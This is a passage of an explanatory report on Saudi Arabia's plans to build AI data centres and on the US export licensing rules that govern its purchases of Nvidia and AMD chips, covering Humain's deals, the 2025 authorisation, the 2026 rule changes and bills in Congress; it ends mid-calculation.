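# Saudi Arabia's AI computing ambitions and US chip export policy

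## The Saudi buyers and the US licence rules

Saudi Arabia wants to become one of the world's largest sellers of compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It has money, land and energy, but it does not make the chips. Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, and the two leading makers, Nvidia and AMD, are American. Sellers need a licence from the US government to export their best chips to Saudi Arabia, so how fast the country can build depends partly on US decisions. In November 2025 the US government authorised a large sale to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on conditions it has not published in full. A year later it rewrote the licensing rules but kept the licence requirement for Saudi Arabia.

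Figures for Gulf chip deals are easy to misread, because they come from four different stages. Companies announce a deal, the US authorises some quantity of chips, the seller delivers them, and at last the chips operate, meaning that they run customers' work. The gaps between stages can be very large. On 19 November 2025, as SpaceDaily reported, Humain announced plans with Nvidia to deploy up to 600,000 units over three years. The US authorisation that came the same day was for the equivalent of 35,000. (Humain was also expanding into data centres in the United States, so not all of the 600,000 would necessarily need an export licence.)

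### The Saudi institutions

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government body for data and AI. Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025, is the only Saudi buyer named in the US authorisation. Its owners are the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company.

The oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain in November 2026, a little over a year after the parties first announced the deal, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with its own AI and digital assets, and PIF keeps the other 51%. Aramco also expects to be a customer, using Humain's data centres to run AI across its industrial operations.

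Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centre capacity by 2030, measured by the electrical power the sites can draw. Mohammed Soliman's memo for the Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), gives a rule of thumb of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or about 2 kilowatts of site power for each chip. At that ratio, Humain's 3 GW would need about 1.5 million chips. One authorisation of 35,000 chips would fill about 70 megawatts (0.07 GW), a little over 2% of the planned capacity. The ratio changes with each generation of hardware, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

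### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. An export licence is permission from BIS to ship a controlled item to a given buyer, usually with conditions.

Suppose a server maker wants to send racks of GB300s to a Humain data centre. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Commerce used it as the unit for counting the 2025 authorisation. The server maker first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes in *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. The list covers the goods, software and technology under BIS's licensing authority. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090.a, and computers that contain them under 4A090.a.

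Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the thresholds for the chip entry. A chip falls under the entry if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. That score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A slower chip, scoring 1,600 or more, is also covered if its performance density (roughly, the score divided by the chip's area) is at least 5.92. Nvidia's and AMD's current data-centre GPUs are far above these thresholds. Most of them are made in Taiwan, but US export law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

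BIS also sorts destination countries into Country Groups, which determine the export rules for each country and the licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying) that exporters can use there. Group A is for close partners and members of export control regimes. Group B is a long list of countries eligible for some common exceptions. Group D is for countries of concern, and its numbered columns show the reason: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for a US arms embargo. China is in D:5. A country can be in several groups at once.

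The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Saudi Arabia in Group B and in two categories of Group D, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology), but not in Group A. The November 2011 edition, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011), already listed Saudi Arabia in both Group D categories, along with Kuwait, Oman and Qatar.

The missile column, D:4, is the one that matters for AI, because BIS made it one of the groups that trigger a licence requirement when it extended its chip controls beyond China. Saudi Arabia was listed there long before anyone regulated AI chips, and that listing now determines whether a GB300 needs a licence to go to Riyadh.

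The exporter, ordinarily the seller rather than the Saudi customer, applies for the licence. The application identifies the goods and their quantity, the party that will receive them, the end users and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, before it decides. The broad test is US national security and foreign policy, and much of the review involves judging whether the buyer will keep the chips where they are supposed to be. BIS spelled out a version of the test in July 2026, when it explained how companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could qualify for easier treatment. It said officials would decide case by case and consider the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record".

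An approval can come with conditions on security, who may use the chips and what the buyer must report. US rules also cover re-export to a third country and transfer between parties in the same country, so Humain could not freely pass its GB300s to another Saudi firm. To check compliance, BIS can demand records and reports from the companies and send officials to see whether the chips are on site. It posts Export Control Officers abroad for this work, including one in the UAE.

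### From the 2023 controls to the Humain authorisation

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, with China as the main target. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* describes how, on 17 October 2023, BIS extended the controls from China and Macau to other countries that it thought posed security or diversion risks. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a user or country that the licence does not allow. The extension covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. Exports of these chips to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and most of their neighbours now needed licences.

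In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the rule would in principle have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and would have sorted countries into three tiers with different levels of access. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier, below the closest US allies and above the countries that could get almost nothing. The rule would also have capped sales by country, which mattered most to Saudi Arabia because it was planning gigawatts of data centres.

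The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May, the week President Trump visited Riyadh, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reported that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS said that industry had complained the rule suppressed innovation and cut off markets, and that it was hampering US diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

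The announcement removed the prospect of a cap, but the older controls stayed. A shipment of advanced GPUs to Saudi Arabia still needed a licence on 16 May, as it had on 12 May, though Washington had become more willing to grant one. Some coverage nonetheless treated the announcement as though it opened the Gulf to chip sales.

That willingness became formal in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House. On 18 November the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding on AI, which Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) described as a promise of Saudi access to US systems. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership". According to ARY News' *Saudi Arabia gets access to advanced US AI technology*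 (2025), it covers more advanced GPUs in Saudi Arabia, faster construction of very large data centres, and joint research. BIS can infer from such agreements what the White House favours, but they are not licences, and an exporter still needs approval for the shipment.

The approval came on the same day as the signing. The Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that Humain and G42, an AI company in the UAE, could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explained this quantity as computing power equal to that of 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. If so, the limit applies to total computing power, and a buyer could get more chips by choosing weaker ones.

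Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these requirements and would monitor compliance. The ceiling is public, but the details of the requirements are not. Outsiders do not know what counts as adequate security at a site, which customers Humain may serve with the chips, what it must report and how often, or what would lead BIS to suspend deliveries. Two months later Soliman, who favours the sales, asked Commerce to publish the terms and to set a timetable between approval and delivery, because chips lose value quickly while awaiting delivery.

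Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, made a stronger claim than Commerce did. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*, that the company had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest GPUs. This is hard to reconcile with Commerce's wording. If BIS was still discussing the requirements with Humain on the day of the announcement, Humain had permission to buy a fixed quantity only once it met terms that were not yet settled, or at least not yet met.

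### The UAE moves ahead

The US treated the two Gulf companies identically in November 2025, but by the following summer it treated their countries differently. On 10 July 2026, BIS issued a rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) and placed it in A:5. Until then, the UAE had been in the same groups as Saudi Arabia, which remains in B, D:3 and D:4.

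Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips across the whole country, but BIS lifted it only for a list of approved parties. The list includes UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and US companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to approve them, but their suppliers still need licences until it does.

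BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. No comparable rule covers Saudi Arabia. If BIS applied the UAE model there, Humain would probably need approval by name, because the exemption for UAE government agencies does not extend to government-owned companies.

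G42 can order more chips whenever it wants as long as it keeps its status, but once Humain has used up its allowance, the equivalent of 35,000 chips, its suppliers have to return to BIS for approval. An American cloud company building in both countries faces the same difference, since its approved status in Abu Dhabi does not apply in Riyadh.

### Saudi buyers after the rule of November 2026

For eighteen months after May 2025, the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS ended this mismatch between the regulations and their enforcement on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect at once but is still open to public comment. BIS announced in *BIS Issues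 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce rule.

The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores the earlier licence requirements for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also adds five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Saudi Arabia is already covered by D:4, and BIS's summary of the rule lists no change to the kingdom's group. For Saudi buyers, the restoration changes the legal basis of the licence requirement more than it changes what happens in practice, because BIS had never stopped requiring licences for D:4 countries.

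Chips sent to the five newly listed countries need no licence under the new requirement if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments. BIS limited this exemption to those five countries, so a US cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision but needs one for Saudi Arabia. The rule also restricts the supply of chips to data centres that sell large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, which affects which customers a Saudi operator can accept.

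Commerce does not appear to have announced any further Saudi authorisation in 2026, but it may have granted licences without announcing them. BIS does not normally publish individual licences, and the November 2025 statement was unusual in giving a buyer and a number. The public record also appears to be incomplete. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system built on AMD's MI355X GPUs was live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Those GPUs are also well above the licensing threshold. They may count towards the 35,000-equivalent ceiling, or they may have come in under an unannounced licence.

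## The cases for and against selling the chips

Saudi Arabia would prefer not to need a US licence. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said Riyadh had lobbied consistently since Trump took office to come off the list of restricted countries (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future*). Most participants in the American debate accept some sales to the Gulf but disagree about how many chips to sell, on what conditions and who should own them.

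### Riyadh's case

The Saudi state relies largely on oil income and is trying to find other sources through its Vision 2030 programme. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told Goldman that Saudi leaders believe Silicon Valley executives' promise that investing early in AI will bring "a sizable non-oil revenue stream". A data centre lets the kingdom export its energy in a new form, since customers in Europe or India can rent the chips over a network.

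The availability of power probably matters more than its price to Saudi Arabia's prospects in AI computing, though cheap energy is a common explanation for why the country should do well. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts around the clock uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year. If Saudi electricity were five cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than American electricity, the owner would save under $900 a year on hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A developer gains more from being able to connect a very large site quickly. Egan similarly listed the Gulf's advantages as energy, capital and the "regulatory cut-through" of authoritarian government.

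Riyadh also wants AI that works well in Arabic and that it controls. Humain plans to train and run in Saudi Arabia "sovereign" models, meaning models under Saudi control. Martin Makaryan, a policy analyst at Johns Hopkins, said one of Humain's main goals was to become the leading developer of Arabic-language models. He thinks the Saudis know they cannot match the United States or China and are aiming to lead in the Middle East. Leber also saw a strategic motive, since Washington would have more reason to care about Saudi Arabia if Silicon Valley came to depend on Saudi data centres.

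### The administration and the chip makers

President Trump's case for selling began with investment. When he arrived in Riyadh in May 2025, the crown prince had already promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Trump was asking for $400 billion more. That week's deals also serve an industrial aim. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes them as an attempt to put American cloud, chip and AI companies at the centre of Gulf plans.

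Soliman makes the fullest strategic case for selling. He thinks the United States and China are in a "compute marathon", in which the side with more total compute leads, so America should add capacity wherever partners will pay for it. American cloud companies could then serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf. Gulf states that build on American chips would also stay "anchored to the American technology stack", because their engineers, software and later purchases would follow from their first choice of supplier.

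Companies make a related argument about Chinese competition. In January 2025 OpenAI urged policymakers to welcome Gulf money, arguing that it would otherwise go to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he supports export controls but that American firms must be able to compete worldwide, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. He has also warned that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, a protected market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported. Huang was defending sales to China in both cases, and his argument applies to Saudi Arabia only if Huawei has chips to sell there.

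### Selling on strict terms

Egan supports some partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the UAE because they bring the two countries closer to the United States, but she opposes unrestricted access. The Gulf states have the money and energy to "outgrow the need for the U.S.", and she worried that Washington would give up its export controls for a short-term trade deal.

People who share her view could choose from several kinds of condition. An American company could own the chips and run the site, while the Saudi partner supplied land, power and money. The company would then decide who gets an account. Inspectors could count the chips against delivery records, which would reveal missing hardware but little about how customers use the rest. BIS could also approve chips in batches, releasing each new batch only after the buyer had passed its checks. The authorisation of November 2025 looks like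 a first batch, although Commerce has never said that a second depends on the first.

Soliman also wants rules on site security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, but he wants them public mainly to give investors certainty. The delivery timetable he asks for would make it harder for BIS to apply pressure by holding back a shipment, a power Egan wants to keep.

### The case for restriction

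The most detailed recent case for tighter controls is about China. In June 2026 David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called compute China's main chokepoint in AI (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). He warned that Chinese companies already rent chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. Critics of Gulf sales also fear that the chips themselves could be diverted. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

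Feith wants American companies to win customers among "trusted partners abroad", so his argument counts against sales to Saudi Arabia only to the extent that the kingdom is not a trusted partner. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, takes a similar position. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) describes a bill that combines oversight of sales to adversaries with faster exports to allies and partners.

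Other objections to selling chips to the Gulf don't depend on China. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, written after BIS eased the rules for the UAE, complains that the policy encourages companies to build critical infrastructure within easy range of drones and missiles. An attack could disable a cluster in Riyadh when the United States most needed it, even if the cluster fully complied with its licence. The article also criticises opaque deals that people associate with "Trump's perceived corruption".

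The human rights objection is that the Saudi government could use the chips for surveillance at home. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that has imprisoned people for what they posted online. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, after he had looked up private details of accounts critical of the Saudi government. Feith writes that AI lets a state combine voice recordings, biometric scans, locations, purchases and medical records to track or coerce particular people. He had mainly Beijing in mind, but any government with the data could use the same method. Language models can also read and sort millions of private messages, far more than any police force has the staff to handle.

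Supporters of the sales can reply that face recognition and phone tracking run on modest hardware, which Riyadh can buy elsewhere, so a refusal would not end Saudi surveillance. That argument is fair for these older tools but weaker for mass analysis of text and speech, because more chips let the state monitor more people. American operators at the sites would help if they could refuse the security services. But Humain is state-controlled, and the Commerce Department has not said whether its conditions limit how Saudi police or intelligence agencies may use the chips.

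### Could Huawei fill the gap?

If the United States refused to sell the chips, Saudi Arabia could ask Huawei, but Huawei could not supply comparable compute in 2026 at the scale Saudi Arabia wants. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s that year. (The B300 is the GPU inside Nvidia's GB300.) The estimate for American production is about 6.89 million. Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to figures Feith takes from public data and company roadmaps.

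Matching the 35,000 GB300s authorised for Humain would take between 22% and 56% of Huawei's output for the year, counting one GB300 as one B300. Humain hopes to deploy 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, or 200,000 a year, which is more than Huawei's entire output even at the high estimate. These comparisons already allow for the weakness of Huawei's chips, because the estimate converts them into B300s. Saudi Arabia could tolerate weaker chips better than most buyers, since it has the power to run more of them, but that would not reduce the share of Huawei's output it needed.

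Huawei would also have to divert the chips from customers in China, where leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly that they cannot get enough advanced chips. Beijing might still order a politically useful sale of a few thousand, enough to train Saudi engineers on Huawei's software and give the company a foothold. That foothold is a more realistic worry than a gigawatt of Chinese chips in Saudi Arabia.

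Feith supports controls and chose numbers that help his case, but the production estimate would have to be far off to change the conclusion for 2026. Later years are less certain because China still buys large volumes of chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and Huawei's output could rise as factories install it. If Huawei delivered tens of thousands of chips to a Gulf customer without a matching shortage in China, that would show the threat had become real.

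### Does leverage survive delivery?

BIS cannot take back chips already running in Riyadh by refusing the next licence. Supporters of the sales answer that the buyer will always want something else from the United States. Soliman notes that advanced chips perform at their peak only briefly before the next generation arrives. Humain's 3 GW target would also take more than forty authorisations the size of the first, so the company has good reason to follow US rules.

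Spare parts and software give Washington less control. Replacement GPUs are also controlled chips, so a cluster cut off from supply would shrink as its hardware failed, but only slowly. Software is harder to withhold, since many of the tools are free to download and an operator can keep running the version it has. Losing access to either would hurt a buyer that wanted to stay at the frontier much more than a government content to run older models on older chips.

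This leverage also depends on Washington's willingness to say no, and its recent record with China is poor. Feith recounts that the administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, then allowed it again in July. In December it approved the stronger H200. It also shelved a rule on subsidiaries of restricted companies after Beijing threatened retaliation. Saudi Arabia can apply pressure too, including through hundreds of billions of dollars in promised investment. An article in Just Security forecasts that the July 2026 rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy, the opposite of what the leverage argument implies.

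G42 and Core42 in the UAE face a deadline next April for keeping their licence exemption. If they miss it and BIS suspends new shipments, that will be good evidence that conditions can still be enforced after chips are delivered. If BIS quietly extends the deadline, that would suggest Egan was right to worry. For Saudi Arabia, the best evidence would be a case in which BIS withheld a batch of chips over a breach and Humain then fixed the problem.

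### Does Gulf capacity add to American capacity?

Whether Saudi data centres add to American computing power or take from it depends on whether electricity or chips are in short supply. If American companies have chips but no electricity for them, a site in Saudi Arabia uses hardware that would otherwise sit idle, and total capacity rises, as Soliman hopes. If power is available and chips are scarce, each GPU installed in Riyadh leaves one fewer for American data centres.

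Chips were scarce in late 2026. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global Market Intelligence, which found that chip manufacturing, advanced packaging and memory had all struggled to keep up with demand. Nvidia has responded to concern about American users mostly with assurances, writing to Senator Elizabeth Warren in June that it was "dedicated to keeping American researchers, academics, startups, and businesses at the forefront" (Nvidia, 2026). The chip shortage makes some displacement likely, but the amount is unclear because power may be short as well.

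The 35,000 chips authorised so far are about 0.5% of estimated American production for 2026, so the displacement they cause hardly justifies a dispute in Congress. Sales of 200,000 a year would be about 3%, and the displacement would be noticeable, especially if other Gulf states were buying on the same scale.

A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who benefits from it. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, notes that Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre with Humain in November 2025. If his company xAI uses that site, the compute will serve an American developer from Saudi soil. That would ease part of the worry about displacement, but the site would still be exposed to missiles. The rest of the worry about displacement depends on whether Nvidia filled Saudi orders while American customers with power already connected were waiting for the same chips, which order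 records would show.

Congress has already considered putting American buyers first. According to Lawfare, the GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve domestic customers before exporting to China and other "countries of concern". That scope probably excluded Saudi orders. The Senate passed the act, but negotiators left it out of last year's final defence bill, according to MeriTalk.

### The three bills in Congress

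Three bills now before Congress would change the rules for AI chips. All three mainly target China, but their effects on a sale to Saudi Arabia would differ considerably.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in licensing. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the Senate version with Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, Commerce would have to give Congress certifications and 30 days' notice before approving advanced chips for countries of concern, and could not license the most capable chips for adversaries at all. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A sale to Humain would therefore probably not require the 30-day notice, but a sale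 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh would, because the House text published by the U.S. Congress goes by where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

The bill could affect Saudi Arabia more through its exemption for "trusted" US companies. According to PolicyRisk, these companies could export some chips without the usual licence if they kept ownership and control of them once they were running. The exemption would exclude Country Group D:5, which includes China, but Saudi Arabia is in D:4. An American cloud company could perhaps equip its own data centre in Riyadh without applying for each shipment, while Humain would still need a licence for chips it wanted to own. That would favour American-run sites, much as supporters of strict terms want. The exemption would also limit how much of its processing capacity a company could move abroad, which partly answers the objection about displacement.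 The effect on Saudi Arabia is uncertain because the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

The Chip Security Act would affect a Saudi sale most directly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips exported to any foreign country, to help detect whether they had been diverted. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which might be a signal that confirms a chip's location or a periodic on-site inspection. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an operator could prepare for an inspection it expected. The wording she quotes allows this, since "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced.

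The MATCH Act would affect Saudi buyers only indirectly. It would push allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Feith says it would use American authority over foreign-made tools if they did not. If it worked, Huawei would have fewer chips to sell Saudi Arabia in a few years, and the American threat to withhold sales would be more credible.

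Supporters are trying to pass all three inside the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The first bill's place was not yet secure in July, although WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported success. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the text of all three bills was going into a manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate bill. It also reported that the amendment would shorten a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern from two years to 18 months. Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill, over its cost and the Iran war. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) recorded that by mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, while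 the Senate's had passed only in committee.

The turmoil at Nvidia in November increased pressure to pass the bills. Huang resigned after revelations that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and he returned 11 days later. Hancock reported that during Huang's absence the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass the three bills, and Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, called for chip controls in the defence bill. Opponents want to keep chip controls out of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that Congress should protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and the final text should appear in December.

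The Nvidia affair may affect Saudi buyers even if the bills fail. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock before Huang's return that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals. During Huang's absence, the company created an export control committee to oversee its trade compliance team, according to Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026). In ABC News' *Nvidia faces challenges despite Huang's return* (2026), Shaoyu Yuan of New York University predicted "longer license reviews or tougher conditions" on big deals. Democrats take control of Congress in January. The Senate Banking Committee has already authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, if he does not appear on 17 December.

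## What Saudi Arabia has announced and what it has built

By December 2026, Humain was running customers' work on both Nvidia and AMD chips in Saudi Arabia. The only part of that capacity with a published size was 1.1 MW, while Humain's targets for 2030 are in gigawatts.

### The plans before Humain

SDAIA, the government's data and AI authority, made the first of these plans. In September 2024 it agreed with Nvidia to extend its supercomputer in Riyadh, which they expected to eventually exceed 5,000 GPUs, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia and Nvidia plan a 5,000-GPU platform* (2024). The following May, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it and SDAIA would deploy up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs for a "sovereign AI factory" and smart-city services. This was probably the same project, since the chip generation is the same and the figure changed only from "over 5,000" to "up to 5,000". Neither appears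 to have reported since that the machine is running.

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that Saudi Arabia was planning Project Transcendence, a state-backed AI group with up to $100 billion to spend on data centres, start-ups and other infrastructure. Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* noted that the government had made no announcement. Verdict nonetheless wrote that Saudi Arabia "has announced plans", citing only Bloomberg's report. It put the funding at $50 billion to $100 billion.

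PIF does not appear to have launched anything called Transcendence. Humain, which it launched six months after Bloomberg's report, does much of what Bloomberg described and may well be the same project renamed. That is an inference, though, because neither Nvidia's announcement of its Humain deal nor the PIF and Aramco statement reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) mentions Transcendence. The $100 billion should therefore not be read as Humain's budget.

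### Humain's deals

Humain's Nvidia deal began in May 2025 as a plan for up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. By August, Humain had Saudi approval to buy those chips but was still waiting for US approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). A plan for up to 600,000 units followed in November. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reported that the first chips arrived at the end of December. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, did not say how many had arrived, but he wanted them running before the new year. Humain launched its Nvidia cloud service eight months later at the LEAP technology fair in Riyadh.

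Humain has a $10 billion joint venture with AMD and the American networking company Cisco, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing*. The venture's first system was live by 31 August 2026, and Humain rents out the GPUs for training and running models. AMD (2026) did not give the number of GPUs or their power draw. The partners plan up to 250 MW more, which would start to come online in the second half of 2027, and up to 1 GW by 2030.

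Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans to install and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Saudi Gazette described them all as Nvidia GPUs, but Amazon's total includes its own Trainium chips, so the number of Nvidia chips is unknown. Humain and xAI have a framework agreement for a site of more than 500 MW, which would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States.

Qualcomm, an American chip designer, was to supply 200 MW of hardware in 2026 for inference (running trained models). Middle East AI News (2026) reports that Adobe is moving AI work to Humain's Qualcomm site, which suggests that part of the site exists.

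| Deal | Announced | Authorised by the US | Delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAIA and Nvidia | Up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Humain and Nvidia | Up to 600,000 units over three years, some in the US | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, for Humain as a whole | First shipment in December 2025, number unknown | 1.1 MW cloud service |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Not announced separately | Yes, number unknown | One system, size unknown |
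| Humain and AWS | Up to 150,000 AI chips | Not announced separately | Not announced | Not announced |
| Humain and xAI | More than 500 MW | Not announced separately | Not announced | Not announced |
| Humain and Qualcomm | 200 MW in 2026 | Not announced separately | Probably some, number unknown | Probably some, size unknown |

Adding up Humain's announcements gives far too large a total, because some are for chips and others are for the buildings that will hold them. The figure of 250 MW appears five times, and some of these probably refer to the same capacity. Humain is building 250 MW with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Riyadh technology company. The state's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, offered financing terms for up to 250 MW in January 2026. The next AMD phase and the first stage of a venture with center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms group stc, are each up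 to 250 MW. Together AI, an American cloud company, is planning a 250 MW data centre with Humain, according to Sharikat Mubasher (2026).

### What is running

Humain's first two data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, were due to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each. Amin announced this plan in August 2025, when construction had just begun, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Humain does not appear to have announced that either site reached 100 MW.

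The Nvidia cloud service had 1.1 MW in operation when it launched at LEAP, as Sharikat Mubasher (2026) reported, and Humain plans to reach 35.1 MW by 2027. The 1.1 MW is enough for perhaps 350 to 500 GPUs, a small fraction of the 18,000 in the original first phase. The AMD system could be much bigger, but without a published size, outsiders cannot tell whether Humain is running 5 MW of AI chips or 50 MW.

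Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures reported in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). The total includes ordinary data centres, which store files and host websites, so it is a poor measure of AI computing capacity. The growth does show that Saudi companies can build data centres at a reasonable pace.

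### From chips to megawatts

In October 2026 Humain announced another plan with Nvidia, to install about 27,000 GPUs with up to 84 MW of capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the breakdown. About 6,000 are B300s, which take 14 MW and were to start being installed before the end of 2026. The other 21,000 or so are from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and take 70 MW in 2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 MW of the Rubin capacity, and Humain's own cloud would get the remaining 20 MW.

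Dividing 84 MW by 27,000 gives about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate:

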